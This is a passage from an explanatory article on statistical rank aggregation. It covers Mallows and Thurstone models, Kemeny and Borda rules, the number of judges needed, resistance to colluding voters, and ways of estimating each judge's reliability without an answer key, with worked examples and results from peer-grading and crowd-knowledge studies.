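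Under every rule, the number of judges needed grows at least logarithmically with the number of items, n. The proof considers the n − 1 orders that differ from the true one by a single swap of neighbours. Any set of m rankings is at least φ^m times as probable under each of these orders as under the true one, so with few judges every rule will sometimes choose the wrong order. By this argument, a 95 percent chance of success when φ = 0.5 requires at least 8 judges for ten items and 11 for a hundred.

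These numbers assume that the judges make independent mistakes around the true order. If the 78 students who ranked ten rivers had done so, at their φ of 0.81, the majorities would have put only about two of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. Their combined rankings had at least 11 pairs wrong, which is too many to be sampling error and suggests that the students shared false beliefs.

### Rules that ignore most of the ranking

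The number of judges plurality needs grows at least as fast as (1/φ)^n, because plurality counts only first places and the items at the bottom of the true order almost never come first. With ten items and φ = 0.5, the ninth item comes first about once in 500 rankings and the tenth about once in 1,000, so it takes thousands of rankings to tell from first places which of the two is better. With 30 items, plurality needs at least about 33 million judges for a 75 percent chance of finding the whole order, according to a lower bound by Caragiannis and colleagues. The Kemeny ranking needs at most 73 judges for a 95 percent chance.

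This is a weakness only when the aim is a complete ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work by Chierichetti and Kleinberg which suggests that plurality is not far from optimal for finding a single correct answer.

Even when judges can approve several items, recovering the true order takes exponentially many judges if everyone approves the same number. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) studies judges who form a Mallows ranking of n items but report only their top k, without ordering them. For every choice of k, the required number of judges grows at least as fast as (1/φ)^(n/2). An approval vote helps order two items only if it includes one and leaves out the other. If k is at most half of n, judges rarely approve either of the two worst items, and if k is larger, they rarely leave out either of the two best. With 30 items and φ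 = 0.5, a 75 percent chance of recovering the true order takes at least 4,096 judges.

Both bounds rise as the judges become more accurate. Judges who made no mistakes would all approve the same k items, so nobody could tell the order within that set. Some disagreement is useful because it shows which items are close to the cutoff.

Caragiannis and Micha's remedy is to ask each judge to approve a random number of items, from 1 to n − 1. The number of judges needed then grows only polynomially with n. Judges who approve one item identify the best, those who approve two help to identify the second best, and so on down the list. Without noise, about n² judges are enough to make it almost certain that every number from 1 to n − 1 is assigned at least once.

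The Borda count uses every position, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a number of judges proportional to n² × ln(n/ε) is enough for it to recover the true order. This is an upper bound, so the Borda count may need fewer. Any scoring rule needs only polynomially many judges if its points fall at every place and no drop is exponentially larger than the others. The veto rule, which gives a point for every place except the last, easily separates the two worst items but has difficulty separating items in the middle of the list.

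With unlimited independent judges, the choice among these rules would hardly matter. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that under the Mallows model, all scoring rules of this kind, including plurality, eventually find the true order, as do all rules that follow the pairwise majorities whenever those contain no cycle. The Borda count and the majority rules also do so under any noise model in which a ranking's probability falls as its Kendall distance from the true order increases, even if it doesn't fall by a constant factor.

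### Computing the Kemeny ranking

A computer can check all 3,628,800 orders of ten items, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case in time growing only polynomially with n. Elkind and Shah note that finding just its first item is also NP-hard. They also mention a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which can bring the total distance as close to the minimum as one likes, though getting closer takes more computing time.

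Young thought the difficulty largely irrelevant in practice. He wrote the problem as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether i ranks above j, for each ordered pair of items. Exactly one of "i above j" and "j above i" must be true, no three items may form a cycle, and the program maximises the number of agreements with the voters. Standard software can often solve such programs even when checking every order would be impractical.

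The Kemeny ranking is also much easier to find for Mallows data than in the worst case. If there are enough judges, the majorities contain no cycle, and sorting the items by majority gives the Kemeny ranking. With fewer judges, cycles occur mainly among items that are close together in the true order, because the majorities about distant items are usually right, so most of the uncertainty is about small rearrangements. Caragiannis and colleagues report that in 2008 Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel devised an efficient algorithm that finds the Kemeny ranking of Mallows data with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

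### Judges who try to mislead

Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, point out that maximum likelihood voting offers no protection against a small group of colluding voters, who may be able to change the outcome drastically. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, two would be enough to change the winning order. If two of the 17 who ranked the options BCA reported ABC instead, BCA would fall to 100 agreements and ABC would rise to 104.

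Larger majorities are harder to overturn. Suppose that a share η of a very large panel reports the true order backwards and the other judges follow the Mallows model. The majority about two neighbours stays correct if

(1 − η)/(1 + φ) > 1/2, or η < (1 − φ)/2.

Honest judges with φ = 0.5 can therefore outvote the colluders if fewer than 25 percent of the panel are colluding. With φ = 0.9, the limit is 5 percent. No other strategy would damage the majorities more, because colluders who reverse the true order already vote against the right answer on every pair.

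The Borda count is far more vulnerable on a long list. With 100 items and φ = 0.5, an honest judge ranks the better of two neighbours from the middle of the true order one place above the worse, on average. A colluder can rank the worse one first and the better one last, 99 places apart, cancelling out 99 honest judges. Colluders making up slightly more than 1 percent of the panel could therefore reverse the two items.

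Young makes a related argument for minimising the total distance, as Kemeny's rule does, instead of the total squared distance. In the example, 21 of 41 voters report ABC, 5 report BCA, 4 report CAB and 11 report CBA. The Kemeny ranking is ABC, which more than half of the voters chose. Minimising the squared distances gives BAC, because the 11 CBA voters are three swaps from ABC and squaring makes each of them count nine times as much as a voter one swap away.

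If the judges' rankings have t wrong pairs on average, the Kemeny ranking has at most 2t, because it is at least as close to their rankings on average as the true order is. This bound doesn't require the judges to be independent or to follow any probability model. For ten items and judges who average 7.27 wrong pairs, as at φ = 0.5, the Kemeny ranking has at most 14 of the 45 pairs wrong, even if some judges collude or all share the same false belief.

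## How can judges be compared when nobody knows the true order?

The methods described so far for recovering the true order give every judge an equal vote. If some judges are more accurate than others, we'd like to identify the accurate ones and give them more weight. We can do this without an answer key as long as the judges make their mistakes independently. Good judges' rankings are close to the true order, and so close to one another, while poor judges' rankings are wrong in different ways.

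Suppose three judges compare many pairs of items. Judges 1 and 2 are each wrong on 10 percent of the pairs, and judge 3 is wrong on 40 percent. Two judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so judges 1 and 2 disagree on 18 percent of the pairs, and each disagrees with judge 3 on 42 percent.

We can also work backwards from the disagreements to the error rates. Score each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so that a judge with error rate f averages 1 − 2f. Two judges agree when the product of their scores is +1. Because their mistakes are independent, the average product is the product of their averages:

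1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2f₁)(1 − 2f₂),

where d₁₂ is the share of pairs on which they disagree. Three judges give three such equations, enough to find three error rates. For judge 3,

(1 − 2f₃)² = (1 − 2d₁₃)(1 − 2d₂₃)/(1 − 2d₁₂) = 0.16 × 0.16/0.64 = 0.04,

so 1 − 2f₃ is 0.2 and f₃ is 40 percent. Two judges are not enough. If they disagree on 42 percent of the pairs, one may be wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, or both may be wrong 30 percent of the time.

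The square root of 0.04 could also be −0.2, which would make the three judges wrong about 90, 90 and 60 percent of the pairs. They would still disagree with each other at the same rates, so we have to assume that the judges as a group do better than chance.

### Giving better judges more weight

In the Mallows model, we can give each judge k a separate concentration θ_k. If d_k is the Kendall distance from the judge's ranking to a possible true order, and each judge has ranked the items once, the log-likelihood is

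−Σ θ_k d_k − Σ ln Z(θ_k).

The second sum doesn't depend on the order, so if we know the concentrations, the most probable order is the one with the smallest Σ θ_k d_k. This is a Kemeny ranking with each judge weighted by θ_k. A judge who guesses at random has a weight of 0. A judge with φ = 0.2 has a weight of 1.61, enough to outvote two judges with φ = 0.5 or seven with φ = 0.8.

In *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, Meir, Amir and colleagues prove the same result for Condorcet's voters, who compare each pair separately. The right weight for a voter with error rate f is ln((1 − f)/f), which equals θ because φ = f/(1 − f). These weights were already known to be optimal for yes-or-no questions, but Meir and colleagues found no earlier statement of the result for rankings by judges of unequal accuracy.

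A weighted Kemeny ranking is as hard to compute as an ordinary one. In *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, Raman and Joachims (2014) use a quick approximation to rank student projects graded by other students. For each project, they count how many others each grader puts above it, subtract how many the grader puts below it, multiply the difference by the grader's weight, and add up the results. The project with the lowest total ranks first. They then remove it and repeat the count for the rest.

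### Alternating between the order and the judges

In practice, we know neither the order nor the concentrations, but each is easy to estimate if we have the other. The usual method alternates between them:

1. Give every judge the same weight and find the Kemeny ranking.
2. Treat that ranking as the true order and estimate each θ_k from the judge's distance to it, as one would with an answer key.
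3. Find the weighted Kemeny ranking with the new θ_k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If each step finds the best order for the current weights or the best weights for the current order, the likelihood never falls, so the procedure eventually settles. But it may settle on a local peak, where changing only the order or only the weights would not raise the likelihood but changing both would.

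Suppose four judges rank four items as ABDC, BACD, ACBD and CDBA. With equal weights, the orders ABCD, BACD and ACBD tie for the smallest total distance, 8. If judge 4 has weight w and the others have weight 1, the total is 3 + 5w for ABCD and 4 + 4w for the other two, so ABCD is the only winner for any w below 1.

If the procedure starts from ABCD, judges 1, 2 and 3 each have one wrong pair, which gives them a θ of 1.18 (φ = 0.31). Judge 4 has five of the six pairs wrong, more than the three expected from random guessing, so the best estimate that isn't negative is θ = 0. Judge 4 therefore has no weight in the next round, ABCD wins again, and the procedure stops. If we allowed negative values, judge 4 would have a θ of −1.18 and count as a vote for the reverse of their list, ABDC, which would then tie with ABCD.

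### The judge who can't be wrong

The three orders were tied, so the procedure could equally have started from BACD. Judge 2 reported exactly that order and so has no wrong pairs, which makes the estimate of judge 2's θ infinite. Judge 2 therefore outvotes all the other judges in the next round, and the procedure stops at BACD.

This isn't just an unlucky start, because the likelihood really is higher at BACD than at ABCD. The table gives the highest likelihood for ABCD and for each judge's own ranking, with no θ below 0:

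| Order taken as true | Wrong pairs, judges 1 to 4 | Likelihood, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 67 |
| BACD | 2, 0, 2, 4 | 116 |
| ACBD | 2, 2, 0, 4 | 116 |
| ABDC | 0, 2, 2, 6 | 116 |
| CDBA | 6, 4, 4, 0 | 72 |

Even CDBA, which makes judge 4 infallible and everyone else a guesser, has a higher likelihood than the sensible compromise ABCD.

A judge with θ = 1.18 produces a given list one swap from the centre with probability 0.117, while an infallible judge produces the observed list with probability 1. Moving the centre from ABCD to BACD therefore makes judge 2's list 8.5 times as probable. The move also puts the lists of judges 1 and 3 one swap further from the centre, but that makes the two lists together only 4.9 times less probable. Small panels are most at risk, because on a large panel many judges' lists would be further from the new centre and the gain would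 still come from only one.

Adding judges doesn't make the individual estimates precise, however, because each new judge brings a new θ to estimate. In *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out that their own measure of a judge's quality has this limitation. If the lists have a fixed length and each judge supplies one, the estimate for a given judge doesn't converge to the true value, no matter how many other judges are added.

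With very few rankings, even the central ranking may be unstable. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025), a study of how mixed diseases progress, had only two to four partial rankings. Repeated runs of existing Mallows software on the same rankings gave central rankings that hardly agreed, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A Bradley-Terry model scored above 0.9. The study used the Bradley-Terry order as the centre and set θ by hand.

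### Priors, more lists and shared parameters

One remedy is a prior that makes extreme accuracy implausible. A prior is a probability distribution for θ chosen before seeing the rankings. Raman and Joachims use a Gamma distribution. In the four-judge example, a Gamma prior with shape 10 and mean 1 reduces judge 2's θ at BACD from infinity to 1.02. At ABCD, the same prior gives judges 1, 2 and 3 a θ of 0.93 and judge 4 a θ of 0.68.

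With this prior, ABCD becomes the best answer, but only by about 10 percent over BACD and ACBD. The alternating procedure still gets stuck if it starts from BACD, because judges 2 and 4 both put B above A and together slightly outweigh judges 1 and 3. Starting from several orders and keeping the best result therefore helps. The prior also pulls the estimates closer together, so judge 4, who looked worse than random guessing, now has nearly three quarters of the weight of the others.

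Another remedy is to have each judge rank several sets of items, but this helps only if we also stop choosing a single best order for each set. Suppose the four judges ranked ten sets and their lists showed the same pattern every time. Judge 2's ten lists, taken as the true orders, would be about 240 times as probable as the ten compromise orders, and adding more sets would make this wrong answer look even better.

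We can avoid this by averaging over the possible true orders. In *Unsupervised Rank Aggregation with Distance-Based Models*, Klementiev, Roth and Small (2008) do this with expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for problems with unobserved quantities. For each set of items, they weight every possible true order by its probability given the rankings and the current θ_k. They then use these weights to calculate each judge's average distance from the true order, and choose the new θ_k whose expected distance equals that average.

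Averaging reverses the result for the ten sets. If judges 1, 2 and 3 share a θ of about 0.94 and judge 4 is a guesser, the rankings are about 13 times as probable as with an infallible judge 2. This is because an infallible judge leaves only one possible true order for each set, while fallible judges leave several, and the rankings' probability under each one contributes to the average.

Long lists have too many possible orders to consider them all, so Klementiev and colleagues draw a random sample. A computer repeatedly picks two items in the current order to swap. It always makes the swap if the new order is more probable, and sometimes makes it if the new order is less probable. They tested the method on simulated judges who each ranked ten sets of 30 items. Two judges were good (θ = 1), seven were barely better than guessing (θ = 0.05), and one guessed at random. The resulting orders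 were almost as accurate as those the method produced when it could use the true order to estimate each θ.

They also tried a faster method, a Borda count in which each judge has weight e^θ, but its orders were less accurate. The weights may be part of the reason. A judge who guesses at random (θ = 0) still has weight 1, so the eight poor judges have a combined weight of 8.4, compared with 5.4 for the two good ones. If the weights were θ itself, the good judges would have a combined weight of 2, compared with 0.35 for the poor ones.

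A third remedy is to let the judges share parameters. Zhu and colleagues describe a version of their model that draws every judge's quality value from one distribution, such as an exponential. Only the parameters of that distribution need estimating, and their estimates do converge as the panel grows. Each judge's estimate then combines that judge's ranking with what is typical of the panel. One can also sort the judges into a few quality levels. Zhu and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of 13 American football experts used three levels.

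### A separate noise scale for each judge

Random-utility models can give each judge a separate noise scale σ_k. Raman and Joachims use the inverse, η_k = 1/σ_k, in their Bradley-Terry model. Judge k then puts item i ahead of item j with probability

1/(1 + exp(−η_k(x_i − x_j))).

Test theorists call a parameter like this a discrimination parameter, because it measures how well the judge can tell items apart. As before, the procedure alternates between estimating the values with the η_k fixed and estimating each η_k with the values fixed.

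The main advantage over the Mallows model is that a mistake about two very different items counts more heavily against a judge than a mistake about two similar ones:

| Difference in value | Right with σ = 0.5 | Right with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% |

The judge with σ = 2 is only 1.2 times as likely as the one with σ = 0.5 to misorder items 0.2 units apart, so a mistake on such a pair is weak evidence of which kind of judge made it. For items 3 units apart, the noisier judge is 74 times as likely to make a mistake.

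This is particularly useful when the judges rank different items. In the class that Raman and Joachims studied, 148 students graded 42 posters, but each saw only about seven. A student who saw seven equally good posters would often disagree with other graders and would look careless if judged by Kendall distance. The random-utility model attributes those disagreements to the posters' similar quality. Raman and Joachims also made a version of the Mallows model that does this by counting each wrongly ordered pair in proportion to the estimated difference in grade.

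A random-utility judge whose choices all match the estimated values still has an infinite η, so these models need a prior as well. The choice of noise affects computing time. Estimating the grades and reliabilities for the posters took about 6 seconds with the Bradley-Terry model and about 8 minutes with Thurstone's. In that Thurstone model, η is proportional to 1/σ² instead of 1/σ, so a grader with four times the η has half the noise.

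When judges supply separate comparisons instead of full rankings, the simplest judge-specific parameter is an error rate. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, call it the probability of flipping, because their judge either reports the true preference or reverses it. Suppose a judge who flips 10 percent of the time prefers A to B, while two judges who flip 40 percent of the time prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are

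(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1.

Gupta and Narayanan then re-estimate each judge's flipping probability by comparing the judge's answers with these odds, and repeat. They also use the items' measurable features to predict which of two items is better. They treat this prediction as an extra judge and estimate its formula along with the other judges' error rates. In an extended version, the flipping probability can vary from pair to pair.

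### Informed judges and guessers

Sometimes the question is only who is trying. In a mixture model, each judge is either informed, with a φ shared by all informed judges, or a guesser. If a share q of judges are informed, the probability that a judge with d wrong pairs is one of them is

q(φ^d/Z) / (q(φ^d/Z) + (1 − q)/n!).

In the four-judge example, if the true order is ABCD, φ = 0.31 and q = 0.5, then judges 1, 2 and 3 each have a 74 percent probability of being informed, and judge 4 has a 2.5 percent probability. Multiplying these probabilities by θ gives the weights for the next Kemeny ranking, which are 0.87 for each of the first three judges and 0.03 for judge 4. A judge with no wrong pairs would have a 90 percent probability of being informed and a weight of 1.06, so one lucky list doesn't get infinite weight. The disadvantage is that we can't use the model to tell whether one informed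 judge is better than another, only whether one judge is more likely to be informed.

Estimating reliability may not improve the final order much if nearly everyone is informed. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) compared several ranking models on artificial data, with and without reliability estimates. The estimates helped only when a large share of the reviewers graded at random. According to the paper, this is because putting assignments in the right order is much easier than giving them the right grades, so reviewers with moderately inaccurate grades still produce good rankings.

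### Average distance from the other judges

We can also compare judges without estimating the true order, by measuring how far each judge's answers are from the others' on average. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2023) studies this method for many kinds of answers, including rankings, numbers and outlines drawn on images. Its main claim is that this simple average is competitive with much more elaborate algorithms.

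For judges who compare every pair independently, the expected share of pairs on which a judge with error rate f disagrees with a randomly chosen colleague is

μ + (1 − 2μ)f,

where μ is the average error rate on the panel. This is the rule for two judges from the start of this section, with an average colleague as the second. Average distance therefore rises in a straight line with the judge's error rate, provided that μ is below one half. On a panel with μ = 0.2, a judge who is wrong about 10 percent of pairs disagrees with colleagues on 26 percent, and one who is wrong about 40 percent disagrees on 44 percent.

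Meir and colleagues call the general result the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. For distances that can be written as a sum of squared differences, which include the Kendall distance, a judge's expected distance from the others is

f + μ − 2⟨b, b̄⟩.

Here b is a list of the judge's average errors, one for each pair in the case of rankings, b̄ is the same list averaged over the panel, and ⟨b, b̄⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The more a judge's systematic errors resemble the panel's, the smaller the distance, so a judge can seem more accurate by sharing the panel's errors. In the version for rankings, Meir and colleagues prove that, whatever the pattern of errors, a judge with an error rate below μ always has a smaller expected distance than one with a rate above 3μ,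 but no tighter guarantee holds in general. For example, if the true order is ABC and nearly everyone reports ACB, then BAC, with one wrong pair, and CBA, with three, are equally far from the panel.

To turn the distances into weights, they halve the panel's average distance to estimate μ, subtract it from each judge's average distance to get an error rate f, and use the weight ln((1 − f)/f). For the four judges from before:

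| Judge | Ranking | Average distance, as a share of the six pairs | Estimated error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABDC | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 2 | BACD | 0.44 | 0.17 | 1.61 |
| 3 | ACBD | 0.44 | 0.17 | 1.61 |
| 4 | CDBA | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0 |

The weighted Kemeny ranking is ABCD. Every weight is finite even though each judge supplied only one list, partly because the method never compares a judge's list with an order that the judge helped choose.

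Judges 1, 2 and 3 are each one swap from ABCD, but judge 1 has a lower weight than the other two only because judge 4's list is the exact reverse of judge 1's. Meir and colleagues also have an iterated version, which recalculates the average distances using the weights from the previous round. In that version, judge 4 no longer counts and the other three have equal weights.

They tested the method on people who had ranked four pictures by the number of dots in them, four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, or four buildings by height. In each trial, they drew ten people at random and compared the weighted result with the unweighted result from the same voting rule. Their measure is the difference between the two errors divided by their sum, so negative numbers are improvements:

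| Task | Borda count | Plurality | Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (one difficulty level) | −1% | −2% | 0% |
| Puzzles (one difficulty level) | −2% | −3% | −19% |
| Buildings | 0% | −6% | −27% |

A score of −27 percent means roughly 43 percent less error. The improvement was large only with Copeland's rule, perhaps because ten equal votes on four items often produce ties, which unequal weights break. With the Borda count, the scores for the other puzzle and dot sets ranged from −1 to −15 percent. The weights also made less difference with the Kemeny ranking than with simpler rules. A rival algorithm was less reliable, scoring +48 percent on one set of puzzles, which means nearly three times the unweighted error.

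The rival did better on simulated panels where 20 percent of the judges were good (φ = 0.3) and the rest were nearly guessing (φ = 0.99). With the Borda count, it scored −24 percent, compared with −4 percent for average distance and −10 percent for the iterated version. The straight-line formula may explain this. With so many guessers, μ is about 0.43, so the line is almost flat. A good judge would disagree with the others on about 45 percent of pairs and a guesser on about 50 percent, a difference that is easy to miss in a few short lists. Average distance works best when a reasonable share of the judges are competent.

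Meir and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that a group of judges who submit similar answers can raise one another's weights.

### Long lists where only the top matters

A judge who ranks 100 items may have thought carefully about ten of them and ordered the rest almost at random. A Mallows model fitted to the whole list would then base most of its estimate on arbitrary choices. BARD, a Bayesian method published by Deng and colleagues in 2014, addresses this by separating relevant items from background ones. It estimates which items are relevant and how good each judge is at the same time, without knowing the true order.

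As Zhu and colleagues describe BARD, a judge first puts the background items in random order, then inserts each relevant item among them independently. The probability of inserting a relevant item at place t is proportional to t^(−γ_k), where γ_k is the quality of judge k. With nine background items, and so ten possible places, a judge with γ = 0 puts a relevant item ahead of all nine 10 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for γ = 1 and 65 percent for γ = 2. Relevant items that land in the same place are ordered at random, so BARD gives little information about which of them is best.

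Zhu and colleagues' partition-Mallows model adds this missing order by reversing the procedure. The judge first ranks the relevant items according to a Mallows model, then inserts the background items among them. The insertions follow the same power law, but places now count from the bottom, so a good judge puts most background items last. The concentration of the Mallows part is a constant times γ_k, so a judge who is good at recognising relevant items is also good at ordering them. Zhu and colleagues tried estimating the two abilities separately, but the results were sometimes unstable.

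The user must choose the number of relevant items. A computer then draws many random combinations of order, constant and γ_k in proportion to their probability given the rankings, and averages them. Each γ_k is limited to between 0 and 10, so no judge can be estimated to be infallible.

Zhu and colleagues applied the model to 34 rankings of the 30 National Basketball Association teams in the 2011–12 season, six from sports websites and 28 from college students. They set the number of relevant teams to 16, the number that reach the playoffs, and used the standings at the end of the regular season as a stand-in for the true order. Each conference sends eight teams to the playoffs, so there are 28 pairs to order in each:

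| Method | Playoff teams identified | Wrong pairs, Eastern Conference | Wrong pairs, Western Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARD | 15 of 16 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Extended Mallows model | 14 of 16 | 9 | 10 |
| Partition-Mallows model | 15 of 16 | 8 | 10 |

BARD's order for the Eastern Conference was no better than guessing, as expected, since BARD doesn't model the order of relevant items. The partition-Mallows model beat the extended Mallows model by only one team and one pair, too little to show that it orders teams better. The methods differed more clearly in how well they distinguished good rankers from poor ones. Zhu and colleagues report that BARD and their own partition-Mallows model did this better than any other method they tried.

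The partition-Mallows analysis also covered the 13 football experts, who had ranked 24 quarterbacks. The earlier analysis, which used a random-utility model with Gaussian noise, had placed seven of the experts in the better group. The partition-Mallows model placed the same seven there. The two models describe a judge's mistakes quite differently but divided the experts the same way. However, both analyses relied on the same 13 lists and could have gone wrong in the same way.

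## How well do inferred accuracies match judges' actual accuracy?

Researchers can test estimates of judges' accuracy by asking questions with known answers, withholding those answers from the model, and comparing the estimates with the judges' actual scores. A group at the University of California, Irvine, did this with quizzes and forecasts in three papers between 2009 and 2014. Two studies from 2026 applied similar statistical models to language models that judge other models' answers, using human opinion in place of known answers.

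### Separating guessers from informed students

In the 2009 experiment with 78 students and 17 questions, Steyvers and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model and a Mallows model to each question. Both models only divided the students into informed judges and guessers, with no separate accuracy parameter for each student. In the Thurstone model, each item had its own σ. For example, nearly all the students knew that Maine was the easternmost state on the list, but many confused the central states.

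The Thurstone model classed 32 percent of the students as guessers on the Ten Commandments and 16 percent on the US presidents. Under the Mallows model, the students' distances from the group order for the Ten Commandments had two peaks, one at 22 pairs ordered differently, close to the 22.5 expected from guessing. Students less than about 15 pairs from the group order were mostly classed as informed, and the rest as guessers. For ten items, a list 15 pairs away is equally probable under guessing and under a Mallows model with φ = 0.58. Roughly one random list in ten comes that close, so a few guessers were probably classed as informed.

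The percentages are plausible, but these distances run from the group order that the model estimated, not from the correct one, so they can't confirm that the right students were called guessers. Steyvers and colleagues did compare the group orders with the correct ones:

| Ranking | Average wrong pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Average student | 13.3 |
| Most common list | 9.67 |
| Best student over all 17 questions | 7.8 |
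| Borda count | 7.47 |
| Thurstone model | 7.29 |
| Mallows model | 7.29 |

The best student is the one with the lowest average over all the questions, and identifying that student requires the answer key. Anyone picking a student beforehand would probably have done worse, so beating the best student is a good result for both models and the Borda count.

### Marking lists without the answers

In 2012, Lee and colleagues tested individual estimates directly, using a Thurstone model with a separate σ for each judge. Seventy students answered six of the ten-item questions, one of them slightly changed. They also forecast the final order of the 32 teams in the 2010 National Football League (NFL) season and the order in which 20 contestants would leave the television series *Survivor: Nicaragua*. They rated their knowledge of each topic from 1 to 5 beforehand, and their confidence in each answer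 afterwards.

The table gives the correlation of each measure with the student's actual score. A positive number means the correlation was in the expected direction. The last column shows how many pairs the Thurstone model's group ranking put in the wrong order in the 2009 experiment, which used different students.

| Question | Rating before | Rating after | Inferred σ | Group's wrong pairs, 2009 |
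|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 2 |
| US holidays | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Countries by area | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 5 |
| Constitutional amendments | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 2 |
| US cities by population | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 7 |
| NFL forecast | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.72 | – |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 16 |
| *Survivor* forecast | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.40 | – |

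The inferred σ correlated more strongly with judges' actual accuracy than either self-rating did on every question. The correlations hardly changed when Lee and colleagues sorted σ into five levels, the same number as the ratings had, so σ being continuous seems to explain little of its advantage. For *Survivor*, all but one of the students gave themselves the lowest possible rating, which left almost no variation to compare with their accuracy.

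The correlations are highest where the group order was nearly right. The model measures only how far a student's list is from the group order. If the group order has g pairs wrong, this distance differs from the student's true number of mistakes by at most g. For the presidents, g was 2, which hardly matters when students' scores range from 0 to 24. For the world cities, it was 16, so the distance could be badly misleading. The amendments don't fit the pattern perfectly, but the question with the worst group order clearly has the lowest correlation of the six.

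Lee and colleagues got the correlation of 0.95 by comparing each judge's σ with the score on the same list from which they had estimated it. A judge who guessed luckily would have a low σ and a good score. The model can therefore be used to mark the lists almost as well as an answer key, but the experiment doesn't show that σ could predict who would do best on another list. A single list gives little information about a judge. Even with an answer key, one list of ten items leaves a 95 percent interval for φ from about 0.28 to 0.90. Lee and colleagues fitted each question separately, but they suggest that questions on related topics could share one σ for each person, which would be closer to a measure of lasting expertise.

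### Twenty-three sets of rankings

In 2014, Lee and colleagues applied the same kind of model to 23 sets of rankings, including those from the two earlier experiments. In a new experiment, 26 students arranged cards to put all 44 US presidents in order, and the correlation between σ and the number of wrong pairs was again 0.95. Many of the other correlations on general knowledge were above 0.90. The lowest was 0.47, for ordering materials by hardness. This was another question on which the 2009 group order was poor, with 14 of 45 pairs wrong.

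The four forecasts covered the NFL, *Survivor* and the two conferences of the National Basketball Association. The correlation was 0.48 for *Survivor* and around 0.85 for the other three. The 2012 paper had reported only 0.72 for the NFL and 0.40 for *Survivor*, apparently from the same forecasts. The later analysis used a different prior, flat for σ between 0 and 20, which may explain the difference. If so, the correlations should be treated as approximate, because they depend on the prior.

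The forecasts are a harder test than the quizzes, since most of the students did little better than chance. A model can still find the few who know something, because informed people give similar answers and guessers don't. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a map of the students who ordered ten films by release date, which places students with similar lists close together. A large cluster of students gave nearly the same answer, and the rest were scattered. Two random lists of ten items differ on at most five pairs only about once in 2,100 times, so such a cluster is very unlikely to come from guessing. The model makes the cluster probable by placing the group order inside it and giving its members a small σ.

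Judges could also cluster around a mistaken idea. Lee and colleagues suggest that students who knew little about basketball may have ranked teams by city size or by how familiar their names were. They propose a mixture of several shared orders to separate such groups, but do not test one.

### Why σ doesn't give a number of mistakes

Students with a larger σ generally made more mistakes, but the line relating σ to the number of mistakes had a different slope and intercept for each question. Lee and colleagues (2012) therefore say that σ shows which judges are more accurate but not how accurate any of them is.

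The slopes differ because rankings reveal only the ratio of σ to the differences between the items. The 2012 prior set the scale by giving σ an average of 1 on every question. Suppose a judge has σ = 1 on two questions, and the items' values have a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Zuk and colleagues' formula predicts that the judge will get about 7 of 45 pairs wrong on the first question and about 16 on the second. These are close to the students' averages for presidents and rivers, respectively.

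That part of the problem can be solved, because the model also estimates the items' values. From these and σ, one can calculate how many pairs a judge is likely to order differently from the group. But the rankings can't be used to determine how far the group order is from the truth, which changes the intercept. A student who reproduced the Thurstone model's group order would have had 2 pairs wrong for the films' release dates and 13 wrong for the rivers, yet σ would have been very small in both cases. A student who ranked the rivers correctly would have differed from the group order on 13 pairs, not far from the number at which the Mallows model usually classed students as guessers.

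Lee and colleagues conclude that their method works best for finding the most expert people in a large pool. To assess absolute accuracy, they recommend testing how well and how consistently people discriminate between items, which requires repeated questions.

### Why the group order hardly improved

In the 2009 experiment, the models that can tell good judges from poor ones produced group orders barely better than the Borda count's, which counts everyone equally. The 17 questions contain 765 pairs, of which the Thurstone and Mallows models each got 124 wrong and the Borda count 127. The Thurstone model beat the Borda count on seven questions, lost on six and tied on four. In the 2014 study, a separate σ for each judge gave the Thurstone model a more consistent advantage, including on all four forecasts. Its group order for the NFL beat every student's. But Lee and colleagues call the evidence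 that it outperforms the Borda count "far from definitive", and the two were similar on most questions.

One reason is that a large panel already averages out much of the error from guessers. Guessers favour no item, so in a Borda count they shrink the differences between items and add random variation. Suppose 25 of 78 judges are guessers, about the share on the Ten Commandments, and everyone's lists vary equally. The Borda count is then as precise as one from 53²/78 = 36 informed judges, and removing the guessers raises this to 53. But 36 informed judges are already enough to settle most pairs that informed people tend to order correctly. The Ten Commandments showed one of the larger gains, with 8 wrong pairs for the Thurstone model and 7 for Mallows, compared with 12 for the Borda count.

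Removing guessers also doesn't correct mistakes that informed judges share, and can make those mistakes worse. This may be why both models did worse than the Borda count on two questions. On the Super Bowl appearances question, the models got 16 and 15 pairs wrong, while the Borda count got 10 wrong. On the rivers question, the models got 13 and 14 wrong, and the Borda count 11.

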